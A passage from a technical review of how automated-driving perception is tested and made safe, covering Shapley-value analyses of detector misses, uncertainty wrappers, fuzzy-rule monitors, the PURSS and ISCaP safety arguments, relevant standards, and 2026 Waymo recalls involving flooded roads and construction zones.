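The choice of reference scene matters more. The software package SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) normally compares a scene with the average over the data. The miss rate in the rainy, occluded scene is 29.55 percentage points above the average of 10.45 per cent. Rain accounts for 13.3 of those points and occlusion for 16.3. Occlusion's share falls from 64 to 55 per cent because the average scene already contains a good deal of occlusion.

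### Camera detectors on recorded streets

Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020), in *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, applied Shapley values to recorded driving. They fine-tuned SSD, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on about 60 per cent of 850 nuScenes scenes and tested them on another 35 per cent, which contained 126,000 labelled objects of all classes. For each object, they collected 22 properties, such as distance, speed and the time of day.

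The first analysis looked at each property separately. It sorted the objects into groups with similar values of that property and took the difference in recall between the groups with the highest and lowest recall, ignoring groups of 100 objects or fewer. The table gives some of these differences in percentage points.

| Property | SSD | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the box in the image | 84 | 89 | 88 |
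| Detailed object class | 70 | 79 | 78 |
| Cut-off at the image border | 43 | 40 | 40 |
| Occlusion | 38 | 48 | 41 |
| Distance | 29 | 30 | 37 |
| Rotation relative to the camera | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Night | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Rain | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Glare | 4 | 1 | 1 |

This measure favours properties with a wide range of values. Box size runs from 88 pixels to the whole image, and the detectors found none of the smallest objects. Rain is only a yes-or-no label, so drizzle and the heaviest rain in the data fall in the same group.

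To consider the properties together, Ponn and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They first removed properties that the others could predict, such as "night", which follows from the time of day. From the remaining 15, the model estimated the probability that the detector had found the object.

In 82.6 per cent of cases, the forest correctly predicted whether RetinaNet had found an object. The forest's average output was 0.63, so always predicting "found" would have been right roughly 63 per cent of the time. The properties therefore contain a lot of information about which objects RetinaNet misses.

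Exact Shapley values for 15 properties would require comparing 2¹⁵, or 32,768, subsets, but a version of SHAP for tree-based models avoids most of this work. For one pedestrian, the forest predicted a detection probability of 0.60, compared with an average of 0.63. Being close and entirely inside the image raised the probability, while being a pedestrian and having a fairly small box lowered it. RetinaNet did find the pedestrian. Averaged over 1,000 random objects, occlusion and detailed class had the largest effects and rain the smallest.

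### Differences between cameras and lidar

*Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) extended the approach to lidar and to ghost detections, which are boxes placed where there is no pedestrian. It tested six 3D detectors on pedestrians in the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. The camera detectors (FCOS3D, MonoDIS and SpatialDETR) found 52 to 57 per cent of the pedestrians, and the lidar detectors (Megvii, PointPillars and TransFusion-L) found 63 to 85 per cent.

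Kuznietsov and colleagues compared three measures of influence. One of them, Kendall's tau, is based on whether, in pairs of pedestrians, the one with the higher value of a property is also the one the detector found. Tau ranges from −1 to 1, but it can be close to zero when detection rises and then falls as the property increases. For example, Ponn and colleagues found that camera detectors do better with objects seen from the front or back than from the side, a pattern that tau could miss.

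Mutual information can capture such patterns. It measures how much knowing a property reduces the uncertainty about whether the detector found the pedestrian. In the rain example, that uncertainty is 0.48 bits. Knowing whether the pedestrian is occluded removes 0.040 bits, and knowing whether it is raining removes 0.005. Tau and mutual information are each calculated for one property at a time, so Kuznietsov and colleagues added a random forest with Shapley values.

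| Error | Camera detectors | Lidar detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | Distance, apparent size and occlusion matter most | Posture, speed and occlusion matter most for Megvii and TransFusion-L |
| Ghost detections | More common at greater distances | Length of the predicted box matters most in the random forest |

The lidar detectors missed people who were standing, sitting or lying down more often than people who were moving. Kuznietsov and colleagues cite evidence that a person's pose changes the number and strength of lidar returns. Another possible reason, which Werling and colleagues mention, is that radar and lidar software sometimes has difficulty separating stationary objects from the background.

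The results for PointPillars depended on the method. Posture and speed were among the strongest influences on its misses according to tau and mutual information, but had little effect in the random forest. In the forest, the length of the pedestrian's box had the strongest influence, and distance and location also mattered. Either these properties matter differently in combination, or the forest models PointPillars poorly.

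### Why rain looked harmless

Weather had little effect on missed pedestrians in all three analyses by Kuznietsov and colleagues, and only a slightly larger effect on the lidar detectors' ghost detections. One reason is that the recordings contain hardly any bad weather. Visibility never fell below 6.3 kilometres, at which an object 50 metres away keeps about 98 per cent of its contrast according to the fog formula. Rain never exceeded 3.4 millimetres per hour, about a thirtieth of the rate in the Ingolstadt rain hall.

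The weather values are also few and imprecise. They come from the nearest weather station, which may be some distance from the car, and stay the same throughout each 20-second scene. The 150 scenes therefore provide at most 150 different weather readings for about 6,000 recorded moments.

Training on rainy images probably also affects how well a detector works in rain. Tremblay and colleagues' detector, trained without rainy images, lost about half its score in nuScenes rain. Ponn and colleagues did not split the scenes by weather, so their training data presumably included rain, and recall in rain differed by only 1 to 7 points. The two studies used different detectors and scores, but the contrast fits Khan's results with rainy training images.

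Average Shapley values measure how much a factor contributes to errors in a particular dataset, not how sensitive perception is to that factor. In the rain example, the average absolute Shapley value is 1.7 points for rain and 6.9 for occlusion. If rain occurred in 1 per cent of scenes instead of 10, its value would fall to 0.2 points, even though rain would still double the miss rate.

Rain's low rank in nuScenes is therefore compatible with the large losses in controlled tests. It is also compatible with Taylor and colleagues' finding, on images chosen for severe weather, that a single confidence threshold fails in fog. A developer can't use the nuScenes ranking to argue that weather is harmless in an operational design domain (ODD) that includes fog or heavy rain.

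### Correlated and missing factors

Suppose again that occlusion affects half the rainy scenes. The average miss rate is then 25 per cent in rain and 9.2 per cent in dry weather, a difference of 15.8 points. The difference would be only 9.5 points if occlusion were equally common in both. An analyst can correct for the unequal occlusion by comparing rainy and dry scenes with the same occlusion, provided the recordings contain enough scenes of each kind.

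This correction becomes difficult when two properties, such as distance and apparent size, almost always change together. If the analyst leaves one out of the model, the estimated effect of the other includes the effects of both. If the analyst keeps both, the model can divide the combined effect between them in many ways with nearly the same accuracy.

Kuznietsov and colleagues calculated Shapley values only from realistic combinations of properties, so the forest didn't have to make predictions for cases such as a pedestrian who is 50 metres away yet fills the image. However, this method can assign an effect to a property that the detector ignores, merely because that property often accompanies one that does affect the detector.

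If nobody recorded a property, analysts may attribute its effect to another property. For example, if most rainy recordings came from dark streets and the analyst had no measure of light, they would attribute some of the effect of darkness to rain. Ponn and colleagues acknowledge that their list of properties is incomplete, and that the data contain no images with very strong glare, which explains glare's small effect.

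In designed experiments, unrecorded properties are less likely to distort the estimated effect of a factor. A tester who renders the same street with and without rain keeps every unrecorded property the same. On a test track, running the combinations of factors in random order makes it unlikely that all the rainy runs take place at dusk.

### When the surrogate is wrong

A surrogate is a simpler model used in place of the detector, like the random forests here. Its Shapley values explain its own predictions, and they apply to the detector only to the extent that those predictions match the detector's behavior.

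A surrogate model can be accurate overall and still make large errors where they matter most. In the rain example, a surrogate that included the average effects of rain and occlusion but not their interaction would explain 94 per cent of the variance between scenes. However, it would predict a miss rate of 30.6 per cent when both factors are present, while the actual rate is 40 per cent.

Classification accuracy can be even more misleading. The miss rate is below 50 per cent for all four combinations of the two factors, so a surrogate that always predicts "found" is right 89.6 per cent of the time without using either factor. Testers should therefore compare predicted and observed miss rates for each combination.

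Kuznietsov and colleagues point out that equally accurate models can differ in structure and so lead to different explanations. Training several types of surrogate would show which rankings depend on the choice of surrogate. When the results differ, as they did between methods for PointPillars, a factorial experiment on the factors in question would provide better evidence than another surrogate.

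### Ghost detections have no true properties

Missed pedestrians have labels for distance, posture and occlusion, but ghost detections have only the values that the detector produced. Kuznietsov and colleagues therefore analysed ghosts using the predicted distance, size and orientation, along with the weather, time and location.

The length of the predicted box was the best indicator of a ghost for the lidar detectors, but an unusual length may result from the mistake rather than cause it. The recorded distance can also result from the mistake. If a camera detector mistakes a signpost 20 metres away for a pedestrian 40 metres away, the analysis records an error at 40 metres.

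Some ghosts are badly placed boxes around real people. Under the 2-metre matching rule, a detection 2.5 metres from a pedestrian can count as a ghost, and the pedestrian as missed. To study what causes ghosts, an experiment could place known objects in a scene, such as signposts, statues or posters of people, and vary their distance and the light. Researchers would then know the true properties of whatever triggered each ghost.

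### Attributing estimated uncertainty

The same designs work when the outcome is estimated uncertainty instead of the miss rate. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026), a lidar detector's reported box uncertainty and its actual position error both tended to rise with distance on KITTI. The two did not match perfectly for individual objects, which the paper attributes to other influences on error, such as occlusion, viewing angle, object size and sparse lidar returns.

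*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) varied several factors together in the driving simulator CARLA, where a car approached a stop sign at 48 km/h. The study combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four levels of occlusion, for 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. It ran five camera detectors and used the standard deviation of their scores as a rough measure of uncertainty, counting any score below 0.20 as zero.

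Fog and a low sun had the strongest effects among the weather factors, and the spread was greatest when dense fog coincided with darkness. However, the published example for fog and darkness shows the standard deviation for only one detector, YOLOv8, so it presumably reflects differences between scenarios rather than disagreement between detectors.

Individual runs suggest that occlusion could matter more than weather. The car needed 25.55 metres to stop comfortably, so the average score had to reach 0.75 at least that far from the sign. With a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, the average reached 0.75 only at about 13.5 metres in clear weather, and at between 11 and 12 metres in heavy rain or a mixture of cloud, rain, fog and darkness.

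Vassilev and colleagues did not calculate variance shares, although their design would allow it. Such shares would describe the simulated grid, where dense fog is as common as no fog, and would need new weights to describe a real city. They also found that testing every combination became impractical as they added factors, and suggest random sampling for future work.

The spread among detectors' scores is hard to attribute to individual factors because it can fall as conditions get worse. If each of five detectors gives a pedestrian a score of either 0.9 or 0, the spread is greatest when two or three of them detect the pedestrian, and it falls to zero when conditions are so bad that all five miss.

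| Condition | Detectors that find her | Average score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, unoccluded | 5 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Rain | 4 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rain and occlusion each increase the spread, but when they act together it returns to zero because all five detectors miss the object. The interaction is −0.80, which a tester could mistake for evidence that rain makes occlusion less harmful. Vassilev and colleagues saw similar agreement between detectors on a real road. When a person stood in front of a stop sign, all five detectors gave scores of about zero at the stopping distance for 40 km/h, with a very narrow spread.

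A factorial test of estimated uncertainty should therefore record the miss rate in every cell as well.

### Choosing a design

| Question | Suitable design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What does one factor do when everything else stays fixed? | Change that factor alone | The answer may hold only for the chosen starting conditions |
| Do factors interact? | Full factorial experiment | The number of combinations grows quickly |
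| Which of many factors deserve a closer test? | Factorial experiment with some combinations left out | An interaction can look like a separate factor |
| How do small errors in measured quantities combine? | The measurement guide's formula | The function must be nearly linear |
| Which factor explains most of the variation in an ODD? | Variance shares with realistic frequencies | Correlated factors have no unique shares |
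| What contributed to the result in one scene? | Shapley values | The answer depends on the reference scene, the scale and any surrogate |
| Which properties accompany errors on real roads? | Statistical analysis of recordings | Missing properties and a narrow range of weather can mislead |
| Does the detector's estimated uncertainty respond to a factor? | Factorial experiment that records estimates and misses | Detectors that agree on a miss appear certain |

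## Using measured effects on the road and in safety requirements

If testers have measured how often a detector misses pedestrians in rain, in fog and behind parked cars, a car can look up the miss rate for the conditions it is driving in and slow down if that rate is too high. Developers can also use these rates to decide, before the car goes into service, whether they are acceptable.

### The uncertainty wrapper

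Kläs and his colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute, developed the uncertainty wrapper for use while driving. It is a separate program that treats the detector as a black box and estimates the probability that its output is wrong. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how it works:

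1. The car measures quality factors, such as rain or a dirty lens. A rain sensor can do this, or a network trained to recognise rain.
2. A decision tree sorts the case by a series of questions, such as whether a pedestrian is more than 15 metres away. Developers train the tree on cases in which they know whether the detector was right, so its end points, called leaves, collect cases with similar error rates.
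3. Each leaf has an upper bound on its error rate. Developers calculate it at a chosen confidence level from new data that represent the ODD.
4. A scope model estimates the probability that the car is outside the ODD, for example from its GPS position. The wrapper combines this with the leaf's bound.

These steps cover the three classes of Kläs and Vollmer: model fit, data quality and scope compliance.

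A leaf with 200 cases and no errors has an upper bound of 3.4 per cent on its error rate at 99.9 per cent confidence, because a detector with that error rate would get all 200 right only once in a thousand times. If the car also has a 1 per cent chance of being outside the ODD, and every output there counts as wrong, the combined bound is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.034, or 4.4 per cent.

The wrapper's estimate comes from counted errors, so it doesn't depend on the network's own confidence. But it is reliable only if the calibration data resemble conditions on the road, and it can respond only to factors the car measures. If nothing on the car measures glare, the wrapper may give the same estimate with glare as without it.

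### Traffic signs over several images

A car's camera captures many images of a traffic sign as the car approaches it. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, extended the wrapper to use these repeated images. They took 1,307 series of German traffic-sign images and added nine kinds of disturbance, including rain, darkness, haze, a dirty lens and motion blur, in combinations based on weather records and street locations. Their network misclassified 7.89 per cent of the images in test series of ten. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.57 per cent on average, and to 3.69 per cent by the tenth image.

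The vote needs its own uncertainty estimate. Multiplying the single-image estimates would turn three values of 0.1 into 0.001, which is far too low if the same dirty lens affects all three images. The extended wrapper instead gives the decision tree four more factors: the share of images that agree with the vote, the number of images, the number of different answers, and the summed certainty of the answers that agree. The table compares the methods by Brier score and by the part of that score due to uncertainty estimates that were too low.

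| Estimate for the majority vote | Brier score | Part due to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Current image's estimate | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of all estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Highest estimate so far | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Lowest estimate so far | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Extended wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

The product has a slightly better Brier score than the current image's estimate even though it is badly overconfident, so the Brier score alone is a poor guide to safety. The share of agreeing images and their summed certainty were enough to reach 0.0356 without the other two new factors.

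The extended wrapper gave its lowest bound, an error probability of 0.72 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence, for 65.9 per cent of cases. This guarantee is probably weaker than it looks, because the calibration images came from only 392 original series, each altered in 28 ways. If each series counts as one independent case, even 392 series without an error would support a bound no lower than 1.7 per cent. Groß and colleagues left out the scope model and used only images from inside the intended scope, so the experiment doesn't test the wrapper's last step.

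### Jumps between leaves

Pedestrians 14.9 and 15.1 metres away can fall into different leaves of a decision tree, so the estimated error rate may jump after a small change in distance. Gerber and colleagues tried to smooth these jumps with a random forest, and with fuzzy and soft trees, which send a case down several branches and weight each one. If a case fell equally between leaves with error rates of 4 and 12 per cent, its estimate would be 8 per cent.

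They tested the methods in CARLA, using YOLOv3 to detect pedestrians up to 25 metres away. The training data contained 1.2 million cases, and the calibration and test data about 400,000 each. Always reporting the average error rate would give a Brier score of 0.203.

| Method | Brier score | Part attributed to poor calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.122 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.113 |
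| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.123 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.162 |

Gerber and colleagues conclude that smoothing involves a trade-off, because the forest has the best total score but much worse calibration than the tree. But the calibration column may be misleading. The usual calculation groups cases with identical estimates and compares each estimate with the group's error rate. A decision tree puts thousands of cases into each group, while a smooth method can give nearly every case its own value. The error rate in a group of one is either 0 or 100 per cent, so even a perfect estimate of 10 per cent looks badly calibrated. Sorting the estimates into equally wide bins would give a fairer comparison.

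In the experiment, the simulator also recorded the distance and occlusion of every pedestrian, including those YOLOv3 missed. On the road, a wrapper can't look up the error rate for a half-hidden pedestrian 20 metres away if no sensor has detected her, but it can still use factors that apply to the whole scene, such as rain and darkness.

### Rules that people can read

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a monitor that learns readable rules for when a detector is unreliable. The monitor describes each image by weather, road type, time of day and five measures of image quality. A learning algorithm groups similar conditions and picks a typical example for each group. A rule then has the form "if the conditions resemble this example, expect an error". The rules are fuzzy, so an image can belong to a group to a greater or lesser degree.

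Salvi and colleagues applied the method to YOLOv5 on BDD100K, using 6,127 images to train the monitor and 2,626 to test it. The algorithm found ten groups and marked two as unreliable. Both showed city streets, one on clear nights and the other on overcast days, each with particular values of brightness, contrast and clearness. They excluded both groups from a written operational design domain (ODD) that follows ISO 34503, a standard for describing such domains. They then compared monitors on the remaining 87 per cent of the test images. All values are percentages of images.

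| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors not caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.2 | 19.4 | 23.6 |
| Decision tree | 19.3 | 22.1 | 20.6 |
| Neural network | 3.3 | 44.2 | 5.0 |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8 | 39.7 | 1.4 |

The paper's abstract claims that the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than other monitors do, but these figures don't support that. The fuzzy monitor rarely disturbs the driving system because it rarely raises an alarm, and it caught only about 4 per cent of the images with an error. In a second test, which counted only missed cars directly ahead, it caught none of roughly 11. The table is also flawed, because errors caught and not caught should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 40 to 47 per cent.

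The monitor did little as an alarm, and neither the decision tree nor random guessing is a usable alternative, since both would interrupt the car constantly. The readable rules could still help developers choose an ODD or decide what to record next.

### Whether the driving software benefits

An accurate warning helps only if the driving software responds well to it. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) tested this in CARLA in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, using an agent, which is software that learns by trial and error. The agent had to drive 150 metres straight ahead as fast as possible behind two vehicles that braked periodically. Its input was an overhead map of the road, and the researchers deleted vehicles from this map to disturb the agent's perception.

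They trained one agent with correct maps, one with disturbed maps, and one with disturbed maps plus a signal indicating which vehicles were missing. Each trained for two million time steps. The table shows the results over 60 test drives in which the type of disturbance kept changing.

| Agent | Reached the end | Time steps spent braking | Distance to vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with correct maps | 0% | 22% | 23 m |
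| Disturbed maps, not informed | 58% | 70% | 38 m |
| Disturbed maps, informed | 33% | 57% | 29 m |

Training with disturbed maps made the agent more cautious. The informed agent braked less and followed more closely, and in one sample drive it closed the gap when the signal showed that the map was correct. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that it adapts to the situation and generally finishes faster. But it reached the end less often than the uninformed agent in all five test conditions, and its drives were shorter partly because collisions ended some of them early.

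In the mixed test, the agent given information about uncertainty collected 16 per cent less reward than the other agent. This suggests that it had not learned to use the signal properly, because an agent can learn to ignore a signal and, with enough training, should do at least as well with it as without it. The paper also appears to report only one training run per agent, so part of the difference may be chance. The result therefore doesn't show that information about uncertainty is useless. However, the signal in this test was perfect, and a real uncertainty estimate would be harder to use.

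### Safe for every credible state

Developers can set a rule for how the software responds to uncertainty instead of letting it learn the response. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules, one of which gives the minimum distance to the car ahead, based on reaction time and the braking distances of both cars. RSS assumes perfect perception, so Czarnecki and colleagues proposed a version called Perceptual Uncertainty-Aware RSS (PURSS).

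In PURSS, perception outputs a set of credible states, and an action is allowed only if it is safe in all of them. If an object ahead could be a moving car or a fixed obstacle, the vehicle must not simply follow it. If a pedestrian could be anywhere between 40 and 50 metres away, the vehicle must be able to stop within 40 metres. An error that doesn't change which actions are safe, such as confusing two kinds of fixed obstacle, poses no risk.

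The rule also shows how reliable each part of perception must be. Czarnecki's 2019 slides illustrate this with two levels, which the table treats as tolerated error probabilities. The last column gives the number of independent trials the rule of three requires.

| Perception must determine | Tolerated error | Share of driving time | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something blocks the lane, and its distance to within 5 cm | 10⁻⁹ | 100% | 3 billion |
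| Whether it is a vehicle or a fixed obstacle, its distance to within 25 cm and its speed to within 0.5 m/s | 10⁻⁴ | 90% | 30,000 |

Safety requirements can tolerate more error in classifying an object than in detecting it, because the vehicle can treat an unidentified object as a fixed obstacle. It has no similar fallback if perception misses an object in its lane.

The slides don't define a trial. If a trial is one encounter with an obstacle, and encounters occur every 500 metres, 30,000 trials take 15,000 kilometres of driving and 3 billion take 1.5 billion kilometres. Two independent detectors that each fail with a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ would both fail with a probability of about 10⁻⁹, and testing each would take only about 95,000 trials. But thick fog can make a camera and a lidar fail at the same time, so developers would also have to prove that the detectors fail independently.

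Czarnecki concluded in 2019 that nobody could assure machine learning to the level required for avoiding collisions, and that it was better suited to reducing risk in advance. He also thought detecting unfamiliar inputs was far from useful in practice.

### From a crash limit to a miss rate

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a template called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. ISCaP links a limit on crashes to detector error rates that testers can measure.

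The argument starts from hazardous misperception patterns. Each combines a driving situation with a sequence of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. The crash probability for one pattern is the product of three factors:

P(crash) = P(situation) × P(error sequence, given the situation) × P(crash, given both)

Developers then split the middle factor by conditions that affect only perception, such as rain, light or crowding. They include the measured effect of each of these influence factors in the calculation, weighted by how often the condition occurs.

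Salay and colleagues examined one case, a stopped car ahead, for the lidar detector PointPillars on KITTI data. The vehicle drives at up to 40 km/h and processes 10 frames per second. Its software keeps tracking a car until the detector has missed it 9 times in a row. By their analysis, an interruption in braking becomes dangerous after about half a second, or 5 more frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses, out of at most 55 frames during the approach.

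A scene counted as crowded if it had more than 10 objects within 40 metres. The upper limits allow for sampling error at 99 per cent confidence.

| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on that rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

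Weighting the two chances by the shares of scenes gives 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ per approach. Salay and colleagues assumed that there is one approach every 500 metres and that every such sequence of misses ends in a crash, which gives an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At 10 frames per second, this bound allows up to one crash every 5,000 kilometres.

Crowded scenes contribute 89 per cent of the bound, even though the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them. This is because the sample was small, with only 3 misses in 67 frames. If 1,479 crowded frames had shown the same miss rate, the total bound would be about a ninth as large. Developers can use the template to find where more test data would help most. The result is also sensitive to the statistical method. The paper uses an approximation that works poorly for only 3 misses. An exact calculation gives an upper limit on the miss rate of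 about 15 per cent instead of 11, which would raise the final bound about sixteenfold.

The calculation also assumes that misses in successive frames are independent. Salay and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in a thousand were missed in every frame, the crash probability per approach would be about 10⁻³, ten times the calculated bound.

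Salvi and colleagues reused the template for their camera detector, but used a single-frame error rate of 23 per cent and did not require 14 misses. Their bound of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame would allow a crash about every 2 kilometres, so it is too loose to support a safety claim.

### Standards and UN rules

ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional-safety standard, deals with hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality, deals with hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a camera works as designed but can't see through fog. Under this standard, developers identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk and search for unknown hazards. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test it. It is a publicly available specification, which is more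 provisional than a full ISO standard. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets a general error limit for detectors, so developers have to derive and justify their own, for example with an argument like ISCaP.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the manufacturer to declare how far ahead the system can detect. The system must also recognise and compensate for conditions that reduce this range.

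### Detecting a flood and driving on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), states that the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during severe weather.

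Waymo recalled the driving system in all 3,791 affected vehicles. In its letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA wrote that on faster roads the software may let a vehicle slow down and then drive into standing water. On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could operate. It was still developing a permanent remedy when NHTSA wrote the letter on 11 May.

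A test that counts missed floods would have scored this encounter as a success. The recall documents don't give the system's confidence or its estimate of the water's depth, so perception may still have contributed to the decision. But under PURSS, the possibility that the water was impassable would have required a stop. Lowering the detector's miss rate would not correct software that drives on after detecting a flood.

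The cause can be harder to identify. In June 2026, Waymo recalled its system again because cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Telling these causes apart requires a record of what the car perceived before each decision, like the one the NTSB used to reconstruct the crash in Tempe.
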